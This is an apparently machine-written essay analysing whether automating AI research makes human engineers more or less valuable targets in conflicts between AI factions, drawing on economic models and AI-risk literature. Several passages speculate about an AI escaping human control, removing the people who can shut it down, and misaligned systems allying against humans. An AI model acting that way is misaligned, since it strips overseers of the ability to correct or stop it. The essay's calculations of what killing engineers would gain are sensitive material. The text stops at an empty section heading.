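# Whether automating AI research makes human engineers more or less likely targets in conflicts between AI factions

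## The question and the people it concerns

Automating AI research means having AI systems take over the work of designing, training and testing better AI systems. As automation advances, an AI developer needs fewer engineers for the same progress. "Engineers" here means everyone whose skilled work builds, improves or maintains AI, including researchers, software and security engineers, and hardware specialists. If rival AI systems ever fought each other, one could try to weaken another by attacking the engineers behind it. The question is whether automation makes such attacks more or less likely.

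One view is that automation makes engineers more likely targets, because it leaves only a few people, who do the work that no AI system can do. Losing one of them would then do more damage and take longer to repair. The opposite view is that automation soon produces AI systems that maintain themselves. Killing an engineer would then do the rival no harm, so an attacker would have no military reason to do it. Both views could be right, one early in the process and the other later, or each for a different kind of engineer.

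### What an AI faction is

An AI faction is one or more AI systems pursuing shared goals against rivals, together with the people and equipment that serve them. The definition includes people because they may take part in a war between AI systems. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two systems with general, human-like abilities set themselves up as a new government. A minority of humanity accepts them, including the employees of a robotics company, who know the underlying technology and what it can do. A world war follows between the humans who accept the new rulers and those who reject them.

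*Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, gives a reason to think that early factions would usually include their engineers. It compares an AI system that works with its makers to one that has to escape from them. The escaping system has more enemies, and it must hide while improving itself, which is difficult. The cooperating system has people who can step in if its self-improvement stalls. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that projects in which developers and AI work together will outpace the others. If they are right, the engineers are part of the faction's strength, which would give an enemy a reason to attack them, though Turchin and Denkenberger do not draw this last inference.

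Several factions could arise just because several developers build such systems at about the same time. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times within one year, the first two successes would be about eight hours apart. They add that the real gap would be longer because most teams work on narrower kinds of AI.

Whether a second faction survives long enough to fight is a separate matter, and the draft *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, contains a simple model of it. Suppose a second AI system begins its development some time after the first; call the delay L. The first system can strike once it has matured and spent a further time A preparing an attack. The second is safe once it has matured and spent a time D preparing a defence. Both take equally long to mature, so that period drops out, and the first system ends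 up alone whenever

A < L + D.

In the model, a single winner is nearly certain when the average lag is 60, the attack time is 6 and the defence time is 3, all in the same unit of time. If the lag is cut to 15 and the attack time raised to 30, the probability falls to about 0.3 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacks will be quicker than both defences and lags, which favours a single winner, but they also expect the lag to shrink as more developers enter the race. Engineers would matter much only in a prolonged war between factions, which requires a short lag or slow attacks.

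If several systems survive, Turchin and Denkenberger expect them to form two blocs, as weaker players join one of the two strongest. Their evidence consists of analogies with political parties, operating systems and soft drinks, and they concede that even the Cold War had China as a third, mostly independent player. Two blocs are possible, but this evidence is too weak to justify planning around them.

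### Why factions might fight, and why they might not

War harms both sides, so two capable systems should usually prefer a deal. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges explains how they could still fail to reach one. In his example, two parties must divide a territory, and one makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The other has committed in advance to refusing anything below its own standard of fairness, because a party that accepts every offer is easy to exploit. If their standards differ, the offer fails and they fight. War can also start when one side believes its threat is credible, the other thinks it is a bluff, and both escalate.

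Torges thinks more intelligence would not remove either problem, because many standards of fairness and many starting beliefs are equally reasonable, and agreeing on one is itself a bargaining problem with winners and losers. Separate development makes a mismatch more likely, since each system learns to deal with the counterparts it meets in training. Torges compares this to human behavior in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Western students offered between 42 and 48 percent on average, while the averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. This is suggestive at most, because Torges notes that when people from different cultures played each other in experiments, they may simply have distrusted strangers.

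None of this requires the AI systems to be misaligned, that is, to pursue goals that their makers did not intend and would not accept. Torges compares the situation to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe and came close to one anyway. Turchin and Denkenberger make the same point with two benevolent systems that each suspect the other of lying about its goals. The systems could show each other their source code as proof, but the code might be fake.

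The main doubt about the scenario is that misaligned systems might ally against humans instead of fighting each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, supports this with a story about colonisation. Two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in a tribe's territory, and a clever member of the tribe tries to play them off against each other. The nations talk to each other far more often, and with far better understanding, than either does to the tribe. Each therefore learns of the scheme and can outbid the tribe's offers, and they eventually divide the land between them. The outcome depends on which parties can bargain quickly and precisely, not on loyalty between the nations, and AI systems would bargain with each other much faster than with people.

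A reader replied beneath the essay that the sides would form differently. Systems that share some human values would gather around humanity, and the misaligned systems would then ally against them out of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. In this scenario, AI factions would still be at war, with people on at least one side.

Historical cases will not settle this, since rival colonial powers both divided territory by treaty and fought each other over it. The disagreement is about whether AI systems can bargain successfully. The essay's argument depends on their deals succeeding, but Torges thinks nobody can take that for granted, because faster talks do not help two parties whose standards of fairness are incompatible. Other writers keep both outcomes open. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses both a war between AI systems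 that leaves the world unsurvivable for humans and an unexpected coalition of AI systems that strips humanity of power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) says "we can even imagine" a coalition of systems with fairly different objectives, which is far from predicting one. The question of weakening a rival by attacking its engineers arises only if AI systems remain rivals. If they formed a coalition, engineers might well be in danger for another reason. Turchin and Denkenberger put an AI's own creators first among its potential enemies, because they can switch it off.

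### Bystanders and targets

Most writing about people in such wars concerns accidental harm. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity "may end up as a 'civilian casualty' of AI conflict" if fighting persists. Still, they tentatively conclude that a world with several powerful AI systems is safer for people than a world with one. Suppose each new system has a ten percent chance of sharing human values. A single winner would give humanity a ten percent chance of a good outcome, but in a large population of systems, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people could bargain for influence as small states do in alliances. The argument depends heavily on conflict being rare, as they acknowledge.

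Turchin and Denkenberger write that bystanders could die because the hardware under attack is where people live or because the weapons' effects spread beyond the fighting. Engineers who work next to the hardware would bear more of that risk than most people. But their risk as bystanders depends on where they are, and automation could leave it unchanged while changing their risk as targets, which depends on what an enemy would gain by attacking them.

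Very little has been written about deliberate attacks, and no work seems to be devoted to whether automation raises or lowers the danger to engineers in a war between AI factions. Turchin and Denkenberger come closest. They list rival AI teams among the enemies that an AI system would try to stop. Separately, they mention scientists, AI facilities and chip factories as possible targets of a pre-emptive strike by a state that fears losing the race. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, they call the risks of AI wars underexplored.

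The closest existing writing is about states that attack or compete for each other's experts. Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, discusses AI experts as geopolitical targets. An article in War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, draws a lesson for AI from the Soviet Union, which had put hundreds of German scientists to work on its nuclear programme by the late 1940s. Applying any of this to AI factions is inference. A state has laws, a reputation and officials who may refuse an order, and an AI faction might have none of these. The German case also shows that an expert can be worth more captured than dead, which matters for any estimate of what a faction would gain by killing one.

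### Four groups of engineers

Automation does not reach all engineers at the same time or in the same way, so the question needs to be considered separately for four groups. One person can belong to more than one group, especially in a small organisation.

Research leads choose which ideas to pursue and judge whether the results are any good. They are few, and much of what they contribute is tacit knowledge, which they learned through practice and have not written down. Programmers turn the ideas into code, run the experiments and fix what breaks. They are far more numerous, and their work is already text on a computer, which makes it a likely early candidate for automation. The view that engineers will soon have no military value fits programmers best, while the view that the remaining few become more valuable fits research leads best, at least as long as they judge research better than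 AI systems do.

Keyholders have the passwords, the signing rights and the authority to start, stop or release a system. They matter because of rules as much as skill. For example, a 2020 Defense One article on wars fought largely by machines describes American military policy at the time, which did not let autonomous weapons decide on the use of force without appropriate human judgement. An AI system could be able to make a decision and still need a person to approve it. However capable the AI becomes, that person is needed until the rules change or a system gets around them.

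Upkeep workers maintain the chips, the power supply and the buildings. They include the people who make new chips, most of whom work for outside suppliers rather than the AI developer. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that each step in making advanced chips has only a few key players, and that engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship. Other organisations have found this knowledge hard to copy. Automating AI research would not by itself replace these workers, because their work is physical. Replacing them would take automated factories, power grids and laboratories, which *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes as much easier for a misaligned system to control than infrastructure that needs human labour. While people still run the chip industry, two warring factions may also depend on the same suppliers, so an attack on those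 suppliers would harm the attacker too.

### Target value and replacement time

Target value is what an attacker gains by removing a person or thing, minus what the attacker loses by attacking. Replacement time is how long it takes before another person or an AI system does a lost person's work equally well.

Two pizzerias on one street show how replacement time affects target value. The owner of the first offers the only cook at the second a $4,000 bonus to leave. While the second kitchen stands idle, the first sells an extra $300 worth of pizza a day. If the rival needs 20 days to find and train another cook, the owner spends $4,000 to gain $6,000, so the cook's target value is $2,000. If a waiter at the second pizzeria already knows every recipe and can take over after one day, the owner gains only $300 for the same $4,000 and is $3,700 worse off. The cook is equally skilled in both cases,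 so the difference comes entirely from the replacement time.

Time can also run out from the other end. If the street closes for the winter in five days, the owner gains at most $1,500, however long the search for a new cook would take. In general:

target value = gain per day of absence × days that count − cost of the attack,

where the days that count are the replacement time or the time left in the contest, whichever is shorter. The costs would include retaliation, and the loss of anyone whose work the attacker also needs.

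Under this formula, automation could make human engineers either more or less likely targets. If automation leaves fewer people at a bottleneck (a step that limits the speed of the whole process), the gain per day rises, and so does the replacement time, because nobody else has the training. If AI systems can do the work as well as the engineers, the replacement time falls to almost nothing, and so does the target value.

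The importance of each group also depends on how long the war lasts. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a clash between two military AI systems that escalates within minutes or even milliseconds, as automated trading did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. In a war that short, losing a research lead would change nothing, because the work would have taken months to produce results. A keyholder who could shut a system down or release it might still matter, if the war left time for a person to act. Losing chip makers would take the longest to have an effect. AI Impacts estimates that AI processors last about five to seven years, so a faction with enough of them could fight for years before it needed replacements, although one that had to expand would run short much sooner.

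## The case that automation makes engineers more valuable targets

The argument that automation puts engineers in more danger is that it gives an attacker more to gain by removing one, for three reasons. First, once AI systems do most of the research, everything else has to wait for the tasks that people still do. Second, fewer people can do those tasks. Third, a faction can restore a lost AI model from a copy of its weights, the numbers that the model consists of, but it cannot replace a person this way. Engineers are also easier to attack than data centres, because they live and travel in the open, while data centres have fences and guards.

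Nobody could copy an engineer before automation either, and engineers have always lived in ordinary houses. The argument therefore depends mostly on the bottlenecks and the scarcity, which automation could change.

### Why the remaining tasks matter more

The economics behind the argument comes from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), which describes production processes in which a mistake in one task can ruin the whole product. The theory is named after the O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because the O-rings malfunctioned at the temperature on launch day.

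Kremer gives each worker a quality, q, which is the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after that worker has done the task. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and ruin the product the other 5 percent. Leaving out capital, expected output is

output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where n is the number of tasks and B is the output per worker if everyone works perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, better work on one task makes every other task matter more.

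Suppose a project has ten tasks, and the workers on nine of them have a quality of 0.9. Those nine tasks together preserve 39 percent of the maximum value. The tenth worker has a quality of 0.95, and the only available substitute has 0.75. Losing the tenth worker then lowers output by 0.20 × 39 percent, or about 8 percent of the maximum. If AI systems take over the nine tasks and do them at 0.99, those tasks preserve 91 percent of the value, and losing the same worker lowers output by 18 percent of the maximum. An attacker would therefore gain more than twice as much from removing the worker, even though the worker's skill has not changed.

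Kremer was explaining wages and the gap between rich and poor countries, but the economist David Autor later applied the argument to automation. When machines make some steps of a process more reliable, cheaper or faster, Autor wrote, "this increases the value of the remaining human links". *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the passage.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add the worker's time to the model in *O-Ring Automation*. Each worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, so if a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. They call this the "focus" mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans and has more time for difficult diagnoses. A research lead who no longer debugs code could likewise spend the whole week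 choosing experiments, and the project would lose more if that person disappeared.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because automation increases the value of the bottleneck tasks. Income is only a rough guide to how valuable someone is as a target, since a well-paid worker may still be quick to replace. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, apply the result to AI companies. They expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, while the work still depends on people for something such as high-level research direction.

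The case for attacking engineers is weak wherever compute is scarcer than their labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how AI systems could speed up the research that produces better AI systems. In the model, a shortage of human labour can hold up progress if AI agents help with only some parts of research, for instance because they lack "taste". So can a shortage of data, or of chips for experiments, for training or for running the agents. If a team spends two days designing an experiment and then waits ten days for a free slot on the chips, losing a designer for a week delays nothing.

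A bottleneck also does not make each person in it valuable. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied the American telephone company AT&T, whose operators connected calls by hand. Connecting calls was a narrow task, but it affected nearly every other activity in the business, so AT&T had to adapt the company and the new technology to each other before automation could begin. An AI developer could keep people in a simple role for the same reason. But losing one operator would hardly have disrupted AT&T's business, because plenty of others could do the same job.

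### When fewer people can do the remaining work

Whether the remaining engineers are scarce depends on which tasks AI takes over. Gans describes work on this by Autor and another economist, Neil Thompson. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with solving problems, handling exceptions and talking to clients. Fewer people qualify for that job, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software instead takes over the hardest part of a job, more people qualify for what remains, and wages can fall while employment rises.

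Automation could reduce or increase the number of people qualified for the remaining human work in AI research. Few will qualify if AI systems write the code and people choose the experiments, but many will if AI systems choose the experiments and people only check that the runs have not crashed.

A simple project shows how much this matters. It needs 1,000 engineer-weeks of work, an engineer-week being what one engineer does in a week. With 100 engineers it takes 10 weeks, and losing one of them slows it by 1.0 percent. Now AI does 90 percent of the work ten times faster than the team did, in 0.9 weeks instead of 9, and then people do the remaining 100 engineer-weeks. The cost of losing a person depends on how many of the 100 engineers can do that remaining work:

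| Who does the work | Project time | Time after losing one person | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 engineers, no AI | 10 weeks | 10.1 weeks | 1.0% |
| AI does 90%, all 100 engineers can do the rest | 1.9 weeks | 1.91 weeks | 0.5% |
| AI does 90%, only 20 engineers can do the rest | 5.9 weeks | 6.16 weeks | 4.5% |
| AI does everything | 1 week | 1 week | 0% |

If all 100 engineers can do the remaining work, automation halves the damage from losing one of them. If only 20 can, automation more than quadruples it. Automation therefore makes engineers more valuable targets only if the remaining skill is concentrated in few enough people. With these numbers, the damage from one loss exceeds the original 1.0 percent only if fewer than about 64 of the 100 can do the remaining work.

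The 20 specialists may have had their rare skill before automation. They could finish their 100 engineer-weeks of special tasks in five weeks, while the remaining 80 engineers did other work. The whole project took ten weeks, so the special tasks didn't delay it, and the specialists could spend the rest of their time on ordinary work. If one specialist left, the others had time to cover the special tasks, and the whole team shared the ordinary ones. Automation removes the ordinary work, so the project's length then depends only on the specialists. The other 80 engineers are still on the payroll, but losing one of them no longer delays the project.

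A faction can respond by training more people. If it taught the remaining work to another 20 engineers, the project would take 3.4 weeks instead of 5.9, and losing one person would slow it by 1.9 percent instead of 4.5. The time saved would be a good reason to do this even if nobody threatened the engineers.

However, automation could make the training harder. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed understanding of systems and code that they need to find errors. Newcomers might never acquire it, since AI now does much of the work they would have learned from. The number of specialists would then shrink as people retired or left, even without an attack.

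### People have no backup

A faction that loses a data centre can load the same weights onto other machines if it has a copy and enough spare chips, but a lost engineer's successor has to build up the same tacit knowledge.

More staff may not make up for the loss. Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one within a single production chain. The 20 specialists in the project are assumed to be equally good. If one were much better than the rest at spotting a flawed experiment, the loss from removing that person would exceed 4.5 percent.

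Kremer also gives a reason to expect the most skilled workers at the late stages of production, where a mistake destroys all the work before it. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and if the result was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. In AI research, the equivalent might be the final check before a training run that will occupy a whole data centre for months. A developer would probably be slow to give that check to an AI system, because one mistake could waste months of compute.

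An engineer's lack of a backup matters less if AI will soon be able to do the same work, and that change could come suddenly. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the benefit of automating one step depends on whether the steps next to it can join the same AI-run block, and the gains arrive only once AI is good enough to make long blocks worthwhile. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may have to automate several tasks together even when the technology improves smoothly. A few steps could therefore stay human for a long time and then all be automated at once. If AI takes over an engineer's work in six months, losing that engineer causes only six months of delay, even if replacing them would have taken three years.

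The damage also depends on whether a delay grows or fades. Cunningham and colleagues do not discuss attacks, but their model can be applied to them. In their model, better AI speeds up research, while new ideas become harder to find. If the speed-up is strong enough, progress accelerates by itself, and a faction that suffers a temporary setback would fall further behind where it would otherwise have been. If the speed-up is weaker, the gap would shrink over time as a proportion of what the faction has achieved.

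The researchers measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. For acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure has been about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, although they see signs that it is increasing. At 9 percent, the delay from losing an engineer would gradually fade. If the figure rose above 15 percent, even a brief absence could have a lasting effect, and attacking an engineer would be worth more to a rival.

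### People as softer targets than machines

Frazier gives the fullest account of how exposed AI experts are. In a July 2025 article in the online magazine Lawfare, he lists five inputs that determine the speed of AI progress: compute, data, algorithms, energy and talent. He argues that the United States protects the first four from foreign interference, but that talent is "dangerously exposed". Export controls restrict where chips can go, companies use cybersecurity to protect their data, trade secret and employment law help protect algorithms, and the government prioritises defending power plants and transmission lines.

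Companies give their employees some protection, such as badges, background checks and campus security, but most of it stops when the employee goes home. Frazier adds that the best-known experts may have private security teams, while less famous ones and those at poorly funded startups may have none. Some may not realise that they have become strategically important. Automation could make this worse if an obscure specialist became a bottleneck before anyone in the company noticed.

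Frazier proposes a voluntary protection programme modelled on witness protection, in which the US Marshals guard people around the clock, usually give them new identities and often move them. He doubts that AI experts would accept new identities, but the government could offer to move someone from a remote area to a city with more police. Putting many experts in one city would save money but make them easier to find. He also suggests subsidies for companies that improve their own protection, channels for sharing threat information with the FBI and other agencies, and clearer law on whether AI experts count as civilians.

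Relying on fewer engineers makes each one more valuable to an attacker, but it also makes the group cheaper to protect. Frazier cites an estimate that witness protection costs a little more than $80,000 per person a year, and he expects protecting people who refuse to live anonymously to cost more. At that rate, guarding the 20 specialists in the example would start at about $1.6 million a year, compared with $8 million for all 100 engineers.

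Protection has its own risks. Frazier cites the case of Nikolai Vavilov, a leading Soviet geneticist. His government had started a file on him by 1929, and Soviet officials captured him in 1940. An expert's own government can be a greater danger than its enemies, so experts may be reluctant to tell officials where they travel and whom they fear.

Frazier is more convincing on how exposed experts are than on what an attacker would gain. He notes that about 200 researchers led the work behind DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and that roughly 50 of them had spent time at American institutions. He suggests that the United States could have delayed the company by impeding their return to China, though he does not endorse this. But if the 200 researchers had been interchangeable, losing 50 would have made the work take only a third longer. The delay would have been larger only if those 50 had skills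 that the other 150 lacked, and Frazier gives no evidence that they did. He also cites the killings of nuclear scientists, but the effects of those killings are disputed.

Frazier writes about states, which already have spies and soldiers who can reach a person. An AI faction would need people or machines that could do the same. A faction without them might find a rival's badly protected network easier to attack than any engineer. The claim that people are softer targets than machines is therefore strongest when a faction can act in the physical world and its rival has good cybersecurity.

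### Skill and authority

Keyholders can remain valuable after AI systems match their skill. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI systems can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. They point out that people could still be doing the work then, because companies adopt technology slowly or because regulation requires humans to do it. *what will remain for people to do*, an essay on the limits of automation, describes another obstacle, which it calls "moral limits". People may want a human to make certain decisions because they call for moral judgement, even if a machine could make them equally well.

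Chan and colleagues propose two records that would show how much authority people still have. One is a survey of AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing compute among teams or releasing a system. The other is a list of the actions AI systems may take and the level of human approval each one needs. The more actions need approval, the more the developer depends on the people who give it. Chan and colleagues also warn that if automation leaves far fewer researchers, a handful of people could end up making the decisions about developing and deploying dangerous capabilities. Those people could therefore gain authority even as their technical skill lost value.

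Authority is usually much faster to replace than skill. Training a research lead takes years, but appointing someone new to approve training runs can take an afternoon, or minutes if the company has already named a deputy. A keyholder is hard to replace only when no rule sets out who comes next, or when nobody else has the password.

If a faction's rules require a particular person to approve a new system before release, removing that person stalls the release only if the faction follows those rules. A misaligned system that had already escaped human control would carry on without the approval. Attacks on people who give approvals would therefore do much more damage to factions that keep humans in charge than to factions that do not.

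A rival that wants a system to stop has a reason to keep alive anyone who can shut it down, and perhaps to persuade or threaten them. The system itself might have a reason to remove them, so the greater danger to these people could come from their own side.

### Whether AI companies are relying on fewer people

AI companies have grown quickly, whereas they might be shrinking if automation were already concentrating AI research in fewer hands. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic had grown from 85 employees to 300 within a year, apparently 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770 since February of that year. By March 2026, OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000, according to Fortune (2026), which relied on a Financial Times report with two unnamed sources. Most of the new hires were to work in product development, engineering, research and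 sales.

Automation seems to have increased over the same period. Epoch AI's industry tracker, *Leading AI companies*, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling about every month. The hiring is consistent with Chan and colleagues' view that headcount could stay high or even rise while people remain the bottleneck.

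The totals are weak evidence about concentration, though. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring partly to sell its products to businesses, so the growth includes salespeople, who do not do research. Even a count of researchers could mislead, because in the worked example the payroll has 100 engineers whether all of them can do the remaining work or only 20 can.

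Some specialised groups appear to be small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She attributes this to how companies spend their money, not to automation. Losing safety staff also wouldn't necessarily slow a faction down, and might just make its systems more dangerous, including to the attacker.

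Pay also hints that some engineers are especially valuable. Frazier cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive that Meta offered many OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, a figure Frazier calls "somewhat unbelievable". If it is roughly right, companies think a few people are worth far more than their colleagues. But the claim comes from a competitor of Meta, and the bonuses may partly reflect how much money Meta had to spend. The claim also dates from 2025, before much of the recent growth in automation, so it cannot show that automation caused the difference.

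Chan and colleagues suggest better measures. They would count researchers separately from product and business staff, break the numbers down by team and seniority, and track the spread of individual performance, using salaries or compute budgets as a rough guide. A widening spread could mean that AI tools help some researchers much more than others. These figures would not show how many other people could take over a particular person's work, which matters most to an attacker. A company could estimate that number by asking each team which tasks would stop if one member were away for a month. The bottlenecks are plausible, but without such figures, the claim that fewer and fewer people can do the remaining work is unproven.

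## The case that automation makes engineers not worth attacking

Even if a few engineers became extremely valuable to a faction, they might be worth attacking only for a short time. Once an AI system can do their work, the faction can replace anyone it loses by running another copy. In the example of the 100 engineers, this is the case where AI does everything and losing someone causes no delay. Killing an engineer would then gain an enemy nothing and could provoke retaliation. The faction would still depend on chips, electricity and model weights, so the enemy would do better to attack those.

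Economists and security researchers argued for several of these steps in 2025 and 2026, but they were writing about wages, companies and states, so applying their arguments to attacks on engineers is an inference.

### Expertise that a faction can copy

Companies today struggle to find and train good people. The online essay *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that this would change if their best workers were AI systems, because a company could make a million copies of such a system with its skills, judgement and "tacit knowledge intact". It could also copy a whole team that works well together, and a central AI system could absorb what all its copies had learned. Only compute would limit the number of experts. The essay gives just a 25 percent chance that such firms will work roughly this way.

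If AI can do an engineer's work, the faction can restore any capability it loses when an engineer dies. The essay does not discuss war, but one of its examples supports this argument. General Motors could hire any number of Tesla's engineers and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving used to train it.

Copying protects expertise only if one copy is out of the attacker's reach. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that most customers resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies, but Amazon could not restore data that existed only at two of the sites. A faction could avoid such a loss by storing its weights in many places, but each copy is another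 that a rival could steal, so a secretive faction might keep only a few.

A copy of an AI system also cannot contain what the system never learned. An engineer may remember from a failed training run two years ago that a certain setting causes trouble, but never have written it down. Times Higher Education's *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable* describes a similar gap in science, where language models can suggest research questions that sound credible but struggle to tell whether a question is truly open or worth years of work, because that takes expertise gained through study and research. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026 that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

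The essay on automated firms does not answer this objection, since it assumes that the AI systems already have the tacit knowledge. They might acquire it as people do, through practice. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain finds it hard to train "research taste", the ability to choose what to study next, because there is little data and it takes a long time to learn whether a choice was good. Once AI has taken over the coding, OpenBrain gives thousands of AI copies chips and research problems, and rewards them for good results. This is fiction, but it describes a way to pass on a skill that nobody can write down. Knowledge of one company's systems may be easier to capture, because an AI system that took part in the failed run could record what happened.

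### How long a loss would matter

Losing an engineer stops mattering once AI can do the engineer's work, so the strength of this argument depends on how soon that happens. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that a co-founder of Anthropic gives a 60 percent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of that year. If that happens by the end of 2028, a faction that lost a specialist at the end of 2026 would be without that person's skills for two years at most. Lermen cautions readers to consider the context when commercial labs make such statements.

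In *AI 2027*, the period is far shorter. By June 2027, most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully, although the best researchers still can. Without any people, research would slow by 50 percent. Three months later, each copy of the company's newest system is better at AI research than any human. At half speed, those three months of work would take six, so losing every human in June would delay the company by about three months. Losing one researcher would usually delay it much less. The scenario's forecast has since moved back by about a year and a half, but a later start would not by itself lengthen this period.

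However, OpenBrain is progressing at ten times the ordinary speed by then, so a three-month delay loses it about two and a half years of ordinary progress. Faster research shortens the delay but increases the progress lost each day.

Faster AI progress makes engineers less attractive targets only in some wars. Suppose that losing a specialist slows a faction's research by 5 percent until AI learns the specialist's task, which takes 20 months at the ordinary pace. The loss then delays the faction by about a month. If research moves ten times faster, AI learns the task in two months, and the delay is only about three days. That hardly matters in a war that depends on something that takes a fixed time, such as building drones. But if the war depends on who has the better AI, the attack is worth as much as before, because a rival that is also moving ten times faster gains a month's worth of ordinary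 progress in those three days.

People might also keep their value until automation is nearly complete. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models how labour income changes as the tasks that need people disappear. Income collapses only if those tasks disappear faster than better tools and other growth raise the value of the ones that remain. For example, if the number of human tasks halves in a year while the value of each remaining task triples, total labour income rises by half. Engineers' income is not the same as their value as targets, but this is a reason to doubt that they lose importance steadily as automation advances.

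### Why compute, electricity and weights become better targets

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work if it has enough compute, and compute grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless that work also grows or becomes infinitely valuable. All bottleneck work is eventually automated in his model, because the amount of work done by humans would otherwise stay fixed while other, equally necessary work kept growing.

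People can still help with bottleneck work after that, but their contribution is worth only the compute they save. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck,

output = A × (compute + compute that the people save),

where A is the output from one unit of compute. Unlike the quantities in Kremer's O-ring model, which multiply, these add up, so losing a worker costs only the compute needed to replace that worker.

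Suppose a faction has 100,000 chips and 20 specialists, and AI would need 200 chips to do one specialist's work. Together the specialists do the work of 4,000 chips, so the faction has the equivalent of 104,000, and losing one specialist reduces its output by about 0.2 percent. If the faction grows to a million chips, the loss falls to about 0.02 percent. An enemy that destroyed a building with 10,000 chips would do fifty times as much damage as one that killed a specialist.

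Restrepo's conclusion that "we would not be missed" is about the economy as a whole, and he also describes a transition in which some workers are very valuable. If nobody knows how to automate a task, the workers who can do it earn a large premium, which disappears suddenly when AI learns the last of their tasks. If automation is instead held back by a shortage of compute, wages adjust gradually. His model is therefore consistent with engineers being valuable targets until AI can do their work, and not worth attacking afterwards.

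In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, apply a similar argument to competition between states. In one of their examples, half a dozen mathematicians looking for new ways to break codes produce perhaps one promising idea a year, at a cost of around a million dollars. AI systems could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so they would be worth using even if each attempt was far less likely to succeed. Generous and colleagues conclude that strategic advantage may soon depend less on scarce, highly trained people and more on compute and energy.

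The example works because a code-breaking algorithm is easy to test. Some AI research is also easy to test, such as making a program run faster. But finding out whether a new training method works on a large model can take months of compute. A faction cannot try a thousand such methods, so it still needs a person or an AI system to pick the promising ones.

*AI 2027* gives a small example of how compute could matter more than expertise. China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models, but its project still advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. When American officials later fear losing their lead, they consider seizing the data centres of other American companies and ask for a plan to attack Chinese ones.

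States are already attacking data centres. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes strikes in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that these sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Data centres are hard to defend because they are large and cannot move, and they are slow and expensive to rebuild. In The News' *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*, an expert from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute calls them a critical building block of national AI capability and expects frequent attacks.

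These strikes are weak evidence that attackers prefer machines to engineers. The data centres also ran payments, email and other everyday services, so the attackers had reasons to hit them unrelated to AI research. The strikes do show that an enemy can reach a faction's compute despite the fences and guards.

If military value shifts to compute and electricity, the people who keep them running also become militarily valuable. Cotra points out that people might still build and maintain power plants even after AI could do so with robots. A power engineer could therefore gain military value even if a research lead lost all of theirs.

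### What an attack on people would still cost

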